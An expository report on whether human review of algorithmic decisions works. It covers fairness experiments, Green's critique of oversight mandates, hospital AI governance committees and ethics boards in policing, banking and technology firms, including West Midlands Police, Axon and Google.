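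Giving specific reasons can make a decision seem fairer than having a human make it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans official letters about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. A human had signed some letters, while others stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letters gave no reasons or only general ones, people rated human decisions more than 0.47 points fairer than automated ones on a seven-point scale. The gap fell to 0.17 points when the letter explained why this particular applicant had failed, and to 0.21 when it explained what would have changed the result. By the study's estimates, people saw an automated decision with a specific reason as about 0.6 points fairer than an unexplained human decision.

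However, people also responded to uninformative reasons. A sentence saying that the office had applied "the applicable regulations" raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. An agency could therefore win some trust with a form letter, much as a court could with a brief review.

### Does trust follow quality?

If trust in review is deserved, it should fall when the reviewer gets worse. Researchers could test this with decisions that have a correct answer, such as whether a claimant meets the rules for a benefit. Suppose an AI gets 90% of them right. A good reviewer who corrects half its errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions raises accuracy to 93.2%. A poor reviewer who corrects 10% of the errors and wrongly changes 10% of the correct decisions lowers it to 82%.

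The researchers would randomly assign participants to see the AI alone, the AI with the good reviewer or the AI with the poor one. All participants would see a series of past cases with the correct answers. They would then rate the decisions and the agency, and say whether they would let this process decide a case of their own, with real money at stake. If trust depends on quality, participants should trust the AI alone more than the AI with the poor reviewer and less than the AI with the good one. If they trust the AI with the poor reviewer more than the AI alone, either they have not noticed the errors or they value something other than accuracy, and the researchers would have to ask further questions to find out which.

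Other participants should learn only that a person reviews the AI's output, which is all that most patients and claimants ever know. If trust rises and falls with the quality of review only among people who have seen the results, agencies could give the public a better basis for deciding how much to trust review by publishing how often their reviewers catch the AI's errors and how often they wrongly override it.

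The hybrid-court study is the closest existing test, and its result is discouraging because brief review reassured people as much as thorough review did. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. But they varied how much effort the judge made, not how often the judge was right.

Some evidence suggests that people care about quality when they can see it. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people judged a model more harshly than a human for identical assessments, and that biased errors widened the gap. In an exploratory analysis of the robot-court experiments, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the human judge's advantage than beliefs about whether John had a voice or the judge understood him. The analysis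 also suggests that assurances are not enough, because participants had already read that the algorithm was highly competent.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a law requiring human review could do harm if nominal review reassures people. The paper surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

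Green first claims that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions invite nominal review, and they also miss most high-stakes government systems, where a human already makes the final decision. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Other policies require meaningful involvement, much as the ICO's test does, but Green finds little evidence that giving reviewers authority, explanations or training reliably improves their decisions.

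Green's claim is too strong for the evidence now available. Judges in Wisconsin made fewer errors than they would have by always following the risk score's recommendations, and call screeners in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores, an exception Green acknowledges. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that an agency cannot assume its reviewers will improve decisions, and the trials and field studies support that claim well.

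Green's second claim is that requiring oversight legitimises systems that agencies should not use. His example is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court relied on judges' discretion to address its worries about COMPAS scores, and upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if scores are not allowed to change sentences, there is no reason to use them, and if they are, the court's worries still apply.

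The court experiments support this second claim, since brief review was enough to make the AI-assisted procedure seem fair. The medical experiments do not support it, because a physician's supervision did not increase trust in the AI. Both sets of experiments tested members of the public, but Green is also concerned with the policymakers who decide whether to adopt a system.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

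Green also argues that oversight policies move responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its operators. Although the police chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, he blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline.

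The arithmetic supports Green's argument. Suppose a detective does excellent work, rejecting 90% of the wrong matches and keeping every correct one. Of 100 matches, about ten wrong ones and four correct ones would remain, so roughly 70% of the remaining suspects would be the wrong person. The detective could have demanded more evidence before the arrest, but only the department's leaders could have decided against using the system. Green would not excuse operators entirely, but in judging them he would consider whether the agency should have been using the algorithm at all and whether anyone could reasonably have done the oversight it expected of them.

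Agencies can also claim credit for a system while avoiding blame for its faults. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a second opinion for its staff.

### Justification and approval before use

Green proposes instead that an agency must justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. The first stage is a written report. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

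| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | Humans decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | Humans decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing this in a laboratory, first with members of the public because that is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring its staff, for instance by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment.

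In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the report before the agency may proceed. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's approval after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, take comments and explain how they responded.

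The second stage could repeat the problem it is meant to solve, because residents who find brief human review reassuring may approve a poor system when the report promises that an official will check every case. Residents therefore need the evidence required in the first stage in a form they can use, such as how many errors the officials caught and how many they added. Green prefers human decisions where the evidence is lacking, but this would lead to more errors if the humans are less accurate than the algorithm, as the car-loan underwriters were.

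### What a person may be owed

Some defenders of human decisions would not be persuaded by any accuracy figure. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia describe the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's view that a court differs from other ways of settling disputes because the affected person can present evidence and reasoned argument. On this view, a machine that cannot respond to reasons cannot judge a case, however often it reaches the right result. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, argues that legal procedures show people respect by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own".

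Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* adds conscience, a judge's ability to see that the law points to an unacceptable result and look for another way. Conscience matters most where the law leaves room for mercy, and much less in deciding whether a camera lens has a smudge.

The accuracy of an AI judge does not refute these arguments. The fairness ratings do not refute them either, because people can be satisfied with less than they are owed. However, the arguments do not justify human review of every decision. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context, but doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. The arguments also do not justify nominal review, because it does not give the person a real hearing.

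A second reply to Green is that someone must be accountable for the decision. A refused applicant needs a person who can be made to give reasons and correct a mistake, and a named reviewer is easier to find than whoever chose the software. Holding the reviewer accountable is compatible with Green's complaint about blame if each person answers for what they control. The reviewer can answer for reading the file and explaining the decision, and the head of the agency can answer for buying a system that is often wrong.

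Letting people contest decisions can also be valuable even if most challenges fail. Suppose 1,000 people challenge their benefits decisions and only 20 win, all because the software misread the same kind of payslip. The agency can then correct the same error in every other case, including those of people who never complained. The people who lose may still learn the reasons for the decision and have an official consider their response.

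Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that to contest a decision, people need to know why the organisation built and adopted the system, as well as how their own result is explained. They need this because they may object to the system being used at all. A reviewer with authority only over individual cases cannot uphold that objection. Green's public approval process would let people raise it before the system decided any cases.

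## What do hospital review boards check, and does it help?

A hospital committee can refuse AI software, limit its use or switch it off, while a doctor who dismisses a false alert cannot stop the software from sending the same alert to other doctors. Most American hospitals that use predictive AI now have such a committee. Its checks can reveal serious faults before a tool affects patients, but there is little evidence on whether having a committee makes patients healthier.

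### Research boards and AI committees

A research ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, protects people who take part in research. It weighs a study's risks against its likely benefits and checks how the researchers will obtain consent. A hospital AI committee decides which tools staff may use in ordinary care. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) explain how UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, divides the work. Its AI committee oversees tools meant to improve care, and the research board oversees tools used for research. They work together so that every tool comes under one of them.

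The purpose of a project, more than the danger to patients, determines which body reviews a tool. American federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that installs a warning system to improve its own care can usually call this quality improvement, which does not need the research board's approval. If the hospital studies the same system to tell other hospitals whether it works, the project is probably research, even though patients receive the same care.

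The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, avoided a formal trial in a similar way. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the hospital's AI assistant, which answers clinicians' questions using the patient's records and medical literature. The hospital's ethics committee classed the project as a "practice study", so doctors could use the assistant in real care without a clinical trial protocol. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to all its physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it over five months.

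Other people did check the project. The hospital's medical leadership authorised it, the data protection officer was consulted on privacy, and doctors from several specialties tried the assistant before launch. The hospital also notified Belgium's medicines agency that it was using an in-house medical device. But nobody measured whether patients did better or worse. That would have needed a controlled study, which Griot and colleagues considered inappropriate for a first deployment.

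The hospital designed the assistant to be optional and to leave clinical decision-making unchanged, but users asked it for possible diagnoses in a quarter of the pilot conversations. In one case the assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the doctors had not considered and then decided to rule out. This was probably good for the patient, but it shows that a tool can influence care in ways that go beyond its official purpose.

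Requiring a full trial of every tool would also have drawbacks, since a language model can be out of date before the trial ends. A hospital could instead introduce a tool on different wards in random order and compare the patients. But measuring the effects this carefully could make the project count as research, and the extra paperwork would give hospitals a reason not to do it.

### Who sits on the committee

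At Duke Health in North Carolina, a vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer of the health system's technology division co-lead the committee, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. Its other members include the heads of the regulation, evaluation and implementation groups. Wisconsin's committee has clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, managers, a law professor and staff from the diversity office. The Mayo Clinic has a separate board of patients and community members that advises its leaders on AI, according to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*.

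Duke's committee reviews and approves models, and Wisconsin's requires a completed assessment before approval. These powers are less useful if the people who want a tool also judge it. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that one team introduce a tool and another oversee it, with no members in common if possible.

Some hospitals separate these roles less clearly. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes an American health system where a committee of radiologists and IT staff approved a radiology project. The committee answered to the head of radiology and the chief information officer. Its members understood the technology, but their own departments were running the project.

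### One tool, from request to withdrawal

A department that wants software to warn of sepsis, for example, first submits a request. Duke requires staff to register every algorithm that may affect patient care, including rules that clinicians agreed on without machine learning (Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*). At Wisconsin, the requester answers some basic questions. If the committee thinks the proposed use makes sense, it appoints specialists to complete the assessment.

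This step works only if staff know they are using an algorithm. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their committee may not know about AI inside a larger product that the vendor does not market as an algorithm. Wisconsin also deliberately excludes some tools, such as financial models with no clear connection to care and some well-tested medical devices that the hospital cannot modify.

The committee then decides how risky the tool is. Joyce and colleagues recommend considering how severe a safety problem could be and how likely it is. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, in which medical-device regulators consider how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software makes a diagnosis, guides treatment or only supplies information. A sepsis warning concerns a critical condition and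 can prompt immediate treatment, so it deserves much closer scrutiny than a tool that predicts missed appointments.

The next check is local validation, a test of the tool on the hospital's own patients. In the best-known example, published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, mentioned earlier, which is made by Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

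At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would flag about 33 of them and about 240 patients without it. A committee could lower the threshold to catch more cases, but staff would receive even more false alarms. The results apply to the version in use at the time, not the one Epic sells now. Other hospitals could have run a similar check on their own records before relying on the alerts.

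Stanford researchers found a similar problem with another Epic model, which predicts which patients may be near the end of life so that clinicians can discuss their wishes. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* compared it with a model built at Stanford. The Epic model identified 20% of the general-ward patients who clinicians thought might die within the period in question. Stanford's model identified 69%, but it also flagged more than three times as many patients. The researchers judged both models against clinicians' expectations so that they did not have to wait for deaths, which means a model that correctly disagreed with the clinicians would have scored lower.

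The same audit checked whether the models worked equally well for different groups. Both models were less likely to identify Hispanic or Latino men whose recorded race was "Other", though they performed about equally well for men and women. Such comparisons need a lot of data. If a small hospital has only ten sepsis patients from one ethnic group and the software caught five of them, the true catch rate for that group could plausibly be between 19% and 81%.

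A committee must also check whether the model predicts the right outcome. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that used patients' healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were, and so wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than white patients. A test of how accurately it predicted costs could have missed this error. Wisconsin's rules call for clinicians to check that the predicted outcome suits the tool's purpose.

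In a silent trial, the software runs on current patients but staff do not see its output. *DEPLOYR* reports that Stanford researchers did this with 12 models that predict laboratory results, and found that the models performed differently on live data than on historical records. One possible reason is that a test result in the historical record may arrive too late for a live prediction. A silent run also led the British breast-screening team to change its AI's threshold.

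Before clinicians can use the tool, the committee examines the evidence and sets conditions. For tools on a faster route to approval, a draft of Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) suggests supplying:

- results from a small, representative group of patients, for example from a review of their charts;
- an assessment of the tool's risks and benefits, including the effects of false alarms and missed cases;
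- training materials and screenshots;
- a plan for monitoring performance, fairness and the tool's impact;
- criteria for updating or withdrawing the tool.

The committee may also require the research board's approval before clinical use. The form has no explicit question about how often clinicians correct the tool's errors or wrongly override it, though a team could include these figures among its measures of impact. Without them, a committee that makes clinician review a condition of approval does not know how much protection the review provides.

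Stanford's three-stage review covers the reason for using a tool, how it would fit into care, and its likely impact. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* criticises this process for having no specific performance test that a tool must pass. A committee can set a separate pass mark for each tool, because no single mark would suit all of them. A false sepsis alert, for example, has very different consequences from an unnecessary appointment reminder. Setting the mark before seeing the results makes it harder to excuse a poor result afterwards.

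After launch, Wisconsin's specialist groups keep meeting to check the tool's performance. Joyce and colleagues also recommend marking AI-related cases in the hospital's existing safety-reporting system and giving staff a simple button to report strange outputs. In the Brussels pilot, however, users rated only 47 of 815 answers, and they gave feedback less often after the hospital-wide launch. In sepsis care, staff may notice false alarms, but they have no reason to suspect the software when no alert appears. The hospital therefore has to compare alerts with later diagnoses instead of waiting for complaints.

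Finally, the hospital may update or withdraw the tool. Wisconsin retired a model that predicted busy days in an emergency department because the department had grown busier and increased its regular staffing, which made the predictions unnecessary. Joyce and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to pause a tool in an emergency, such as when it starts harming patients. A review of 25 published frameworks, summarised in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, found that 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

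### How many hospitals test their tools

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 national survey of American hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 66% said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it. The table shows the share that had checked all or most of their predictive models.

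| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored or evaluated after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| At least 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Belonging to a larger system seems to matter more than a hospital's size. A small hospital in a system can share specialists and test results that an independent hospital would have to find for itself. But the survey asked about tests using data from the hospital "or health system", so some hospitals may have answered yes because of tests on patients elsewhere in the system. Those tests are weaker evidence of how a tool performs on a hospital's own patients.

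These results are also self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals invited responded. In 15% of hospitals, the respondent did not know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and in 21% they did not know whether anyone had tested for bias. The respondent was usually the chief information officer, so some committees may not be telling even senior staff what they find.

The survey asked about testing only for predictive models, just before generative AI became common. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. The most common use was drafting notes from conversations with patients. To test such a tool, a committee has to look for invented or missing details in the notes, not just compare risk scores with later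 diagnoses.

Money is another difficulty for small hospitals. In a market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders, summarised by Advisory Board (2025), the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its IT quality or safety budget on AI governance in 2026. The figure was 6.8% for large health systems and 2.3% for small hospitals. Hussein and colleagues found that published advice tends to assume the resources of a large academic centre. They propose a five-level scale so that hospitals can aim for a standard they can afford.

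### National guidance and a voluntary certificate

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that develops standards for medical AI. The guidance has seven elements, including a governance structure, ongoing quality checks and voluntary reporting of AI-related safety problems, according to *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* in Becker's Hospital Review. It also recommends that hospitals validate AI tools locally. Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance, which the Joint Commission and CHAI call an "initial, high-level document".

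The Joint Commission went further in June 2026 by offering a voluntary certificate. Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) explains that the certificate covers a hospital's governance, data management, efforts to reduce risk and bias, monitoring, staff training, and transparency. It does not certify individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate.

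Certification may encourage hospitals to create committees and keep better records. But a certified hospital could still use an inaccurate sepsis model if its committee followed the right procedure but made a bad decision. Patients who see the certificate may not realise this and may be reassured, as people in the court experiments were by a brief human review.

### The evidence that committees help

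Committees have so far mostly reported how many tools they oversee. Duke's committee was managing 52 models in 2022, according to *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022). That year, Wisconsin's committee reported ten deployments, two retirements and one tool stopped before launch for poor performance. Some of the ten deployments replaced earlier versions with better ones, so the committee seems to have done more than approve whatever it received.

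Still, one refusal is hard to interpret. The committee may have improved weak proposals before they reached a decision, or departments may have stopped proposing tools they expected it to reject. The committee may also have approved tools it should have refused. Wisconsin did not report removing any tool after launch because of errors, which could mean the tools worked well or nobody noticed their errors.

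Silent trials can make it easier to judge whether a committee was right to reject a tool. A hospital never sees how a rejected tool would have affected care, much as a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. But the hospital can at least check whether the tool was accurate by comparing its predictions from a silent trial with what happened to patients. It could do the same for a sample of approved tools to check the committee's judgment.

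Committee review also delays useful tools and takes staff time, neither of which appears in an incident report. If a sepsis tool would prevent two deaths a month, a six-month review would mean 12 more deaths, though rushing a bad tool into use could cause more. A committee that recorded how long each review took and how many staff hours it used could see where to save time, perhaps by giving low-risk tools a shorter review.

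A hospital may want a review committee even if the committee does little for patients. Hashimoto and colleagues note that hospitals can be liable for negligently introducing or overseeing AI. A committee produces records the hospital can use to defend itself, but those records could show that its procedures were careful without showing that patients were safer.

Some tools that passed such checks have had promising results. At UW Health, researchers tested an opioid-screening tool for equal performance across racial groups before launch. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* reports that patients after the launch had 47% lower odds of returning to hospital within 30 days than patients before it. Other changes in the same period may explain some of the fall, and readmission was not the study's main outcome. Even if the tool caused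 the whole fall, the study cannot show whether patients would have done worse without the committee's checks.

A large health system that plans to introduce committee review at all its hospitals could test whether it helps by choosing at random which ones start first. Simply comparing hospitals with and without committees would be misleading, because those with committees are likely to have more money and specialists. In the randomized test, researchers could compare missed diagnoses, needless treatment, deaths and how long useful tools took to reach patients. Joyce and colleagues warn that ordinary safety reports often miss AI's part in an error, so researchers would need to collect these outcomes in the same way at every hospital. Otherwise, a hospital with a new committee might look more dangerous only because it had started looking for problems.

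## Do ethics committees in policing, banking and technology firms have influence?

Ethics committees in policing and technology firms usually have less formal power than hospital AI committees, because they only advise. Some still influence decisions. An English police force removed data from one model and shelved another, partly because of its committee's advice. But other organisations have announced products against their committee's advice, or closed the committee before it met. Five features help to explain the difference: who appoints the committee, what it sees, when it sees it, whether it publishes its advice, and whether it can stop a project.

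### The West Midlands committee

In 2019 the police and crime commissioner for the West Midlands, the elected official who oversees the region's police, set up a committee to advise on the force's data projects. Its members include police representatives, lay people, and academics in fields such as law, computer science and ethics. Every three months, data scientists from the force's analytics lab present projects to it, some of which are only ideas. The committee can recommend approving a project, approving it with minor or major changes, or rejecting it. It can also ask for more information, or advise on whether to continue with a tool already in use. The chief constable decides whether the police use a tool.

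*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of the committee's influence. The researchers read the committee's minutes and interviewed ten of its members, six police and lab staff, and ten community representatives. The study is not fully independent, because Marion Oswald chairs the committee and one of her co-researchers was a member. Researchers with no direct link to the committee analysed the interviews with its members.

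One of the proposals was a model called Most Serious Violence, part of a national project funded by the Home Office. It was meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. According to a police interviewee, the developers told the committee they could do this with 54% accuracy, and the committee kept replying that this was not good enough. It later turned out that the code contained an error and the true figure was much lower. The interviewee said the police shelved the project "partly as a result" of this episode.

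The committee deserves some credit, since it objected to the model even when judging it by the developers' own figures. But the coding error might have ended the project anyway, and interviews can't show what would have happened without the committee.

The second proposal, the Integrated Offender Management model, estimates how likely a known offender is to commit a high-harm crime within two years. The committee worried that stop-and-search records would bring racial bias into the model, because police stop some groups disproportionately. The lab removed the records of searches that had found nothing. A police interviewee said that removing data in this way had not made the model less accurate. When the committee asked whether the remaining data could indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity, the lab ran a test and reported that it could not.

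The police have been less willing to give up data they consider useful. In 2022 an internal evaluation recommended adding records of people the police had suspected of a crime but not charged. The lab argued that offender managers already used this information and that it would improve the predictions. Committee members objected that adding the records could undermine the presumption of innocence and greatly increase the number of people flagged as high-risk. The two sides were still discussing the proposal in mid-2024. A force can more easily follow advice that requires it to give up little, so the number of recommendations it accepts is a poor measure of a committee's influence.

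The same model shows how a committee can overlook a problem in its own papers. The evaluation, covering September 2021 to April 2022, reported 92% accuracy. The model identified 75% of the offenders who went on to high-harm crime and correctly cleared 93% of the rest. Those rates imply that about 54 in every 1,000 offenders went on to high-harm crime, and that the model flagged about 41 of them along with 66 others. So 62% of the people it flagged did not go on to high-harm crime, and a model that flagged nobody would have been about 95% accurate. The share of correct flags had fallen since the first tests, but Oswald and colleagues found no record that the committee commented on this. The evaluation also suggested that offender managers made little use of the predictions, which limits how much good or harm the committee's advice could have done.

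### What happens to the advice

A police interviewee complained that some finished tools were unused because staff were waiting for permission, although the committee has no authority to give or refuse it. The lab also anticipates objections. One member of the police and lab staff said they had warned colleagues that the lab was not prepared to defend certain ideas to the committee. The minutes don't record this kind of influence, because the committee never sees the proposals that the lab has dropped or rewritten.

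However, some projects ended for reasons unrelated to the committee. In March 2022, the West Midlands force began using the national project's tool for identifying modern slavery. The project closed that autumn after its funding ended, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023). In another case, the lab abandoned a project before the committee discussed it, and the committee commended the lab for being willing to stop.

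The committee depends on the police for information. When a member asked for outside legal advice on the modern slavery model, the project team replied that the police's own lawyers had advised on it and that it was "not clear what is to be gained" from a second opinion (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *26032020 EC Responses and Advice*, 2020). Members also told Oswald and colleagues that they lacked information about how officers would use the tools. There was no clear procedure for bringing a tool back to the committee once it was in use, so members could not easily learn whether their advice had worked.

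The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes the panel's advice on an AI chatbot that answers calls to the police's non-emergency number. After the panel raised concerns, the force began telling callers that they were not talking to a real person, and redesigned the system so that they could reach one. The panel also asked the lab to do more work on an algorithm for identifying high-risk stalking cases, because it could produce many false alarms and missed cases. This is the panel's own account, but an outsider could check the changes to the chatbot by calling the number.

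### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have a more technical form of internal review, called model risk management. A bank can lose money if its models are wrong or if staff misuse them, so people who did not build a model are supposed to examine it. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their main guidance on this review. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the faults corrected.

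Validators, the staff who check a bank's models, would first examine a credit model's design, assumptions and data. They would then compare its predictions with what borrowers did, and keep monitoring it as customers and the economy changed. They normally start before the bank uses the model, but the guidance allows a bank to use it first, with extra controls, if the need is urgent. A model bought from another company is harder to check, because the vendor may keep its code and data secret.

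Validators usually see far more of a model than an ethics committee does. But they look mainly for risks to the bank, and a model can be profitable while treating some applicants unfairly. The guidance is also voluntary, so regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software. Many of the German lending systems described earlier use fixed rules, so it would not cover similar systems in America.

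The guidance does not recommend testing the people who review a model's output. Its closest recommendation is to check results to assess expert judgment, but this refers to judgment built into the model's design, not a loan officer's decision to override the model. A validator could therefore approve an accurate credit model without noticing that loan officers' overrides make the final decisions worse. Under the guidance, though, a sound model can be risky if staff misuse it, which gives a validator a reason to examine overrides.

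The regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance for bank examiners on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). That guidance had discussed overrides of credit scores and how banks should track them. Banks can still track overrides, but they can check only those that led to a loan, because they can't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

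The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks and make clear who is accountable for them. According to Digital Policy Alert, the requirements for oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle start a year later.

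Fintech News Singapore reported that a November 2025 draft of the guidelines listed human oversight among these controls, alongside testing and monitoring. This places the reviewer under risk management more clearly than the American guidance does. But a bank could have human oversight as a control without ever testing whether it works.

In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping someone accountable overall matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). A senior manager who must answer for bad lending decisions has a reason to find out whether human reviewers improve the bank's lending.

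### Axon and Google

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and a majority voted against it.

Soon afterwards, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones that could be stationed in schools. Nine members of the ethics board resigned. They said the company had bypassed the board, and they objected to the constant surveillance the system would involve. Axon paused the project within days. Smith said he had wanted to start a public discussion and regretted that the members had left before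 the company could address their questions.

The board's formal advice did not prevent the announcement. The resignations may have helped to stop the project, but many other people were also criticising it. Even the advice that Axon accepted did not have a permanent effect. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces on a watchlist.

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council to advise it on difficult questions about AI, but closed it about a week later, before it had given any advice. Thousands of employees had signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member had resigned. Google said that the council could not work as intended in the current environment and that the company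 would find other ways to get outside opinions. Google had chosen the members itself, so its employees and outside critics could only object after the announcement.

Axon has since created a new advisory council on ethics and equity, while Google has relied mainly on internal review. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay the release of a model over safety concerns. This committee has more authority than Axon's or Google's outside advisers had. But its members are also company directors, and outsiders cannot judge its work unless OpenAI publishes what the committee asked for and what changed as a result.

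### Review before research funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review attaches a financial consequence to its advice. It fills a gap left by the boards that protect research participants, because US federal rules bar those boards from considering the possible long-range effects of applying research findings. A project that uses only public data might not need their review at all, even if its results could later help governments track people.

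Researchers applying for certain AI grants at Stanford must write a statement on how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement with the proposal and may ask for changes or further discussion. The university releases the money only after the researchers have completed the process.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, reported in 2021 on its first year, which covered 41 proposals. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, the possible misuse of results, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

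The survey recorded the researchers' own impressions, and they had a reason to be polite about a process that controlled their funding. It had no comparison group of researchers funded without the review. A project's influence on society may also depend on decisions that other people make years later. Still, the review happens early enough that researchers can change their data or methods before spending the grant.

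### Ethics as cover

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for committees that make an organisation look responsible without giving anyone power to restrain it. The table compares the five bodies.

| Body | Who chooses members | What it sees | When | Is its advice public? | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands committee | The commissioner's office appointed the chair | Briefing papers and presentations | From the idea onwards, with no clear procedure after launch | Mostly | No |
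| Bank model validators | The bank | The model's design, data and results | Usually before use, then during use | Normally not | Only if the bank gives them that authority |
| Axon's first ethics board | Axon | Products Axon consulted it about | Usually before launch | Some of it | No |
| Google's external council | Google | Nothing, as it never met | Never | It gave none | No |
| Stanford's review | The university | The proposal and a statement of risks | Before funding | Only overall findings | It can hold up the grant |

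Most of these bodies lack power, as critics say, but some have still had influence. The West Midlands committee changed what data a model used, and Axon kept facial recognition off its cameras for several years after its board advised against it. These bodies could not compel anyone, so their influence depended on managers who were willing to ask for advice and wait for the answer. When Axon's chief executive stopped waiting, the board's only option was to resign. The well-known cases are too few to show which of the five features matters most, and they may overstate how often committees fail, since a public resignation attracts more attention than a changed dataset.

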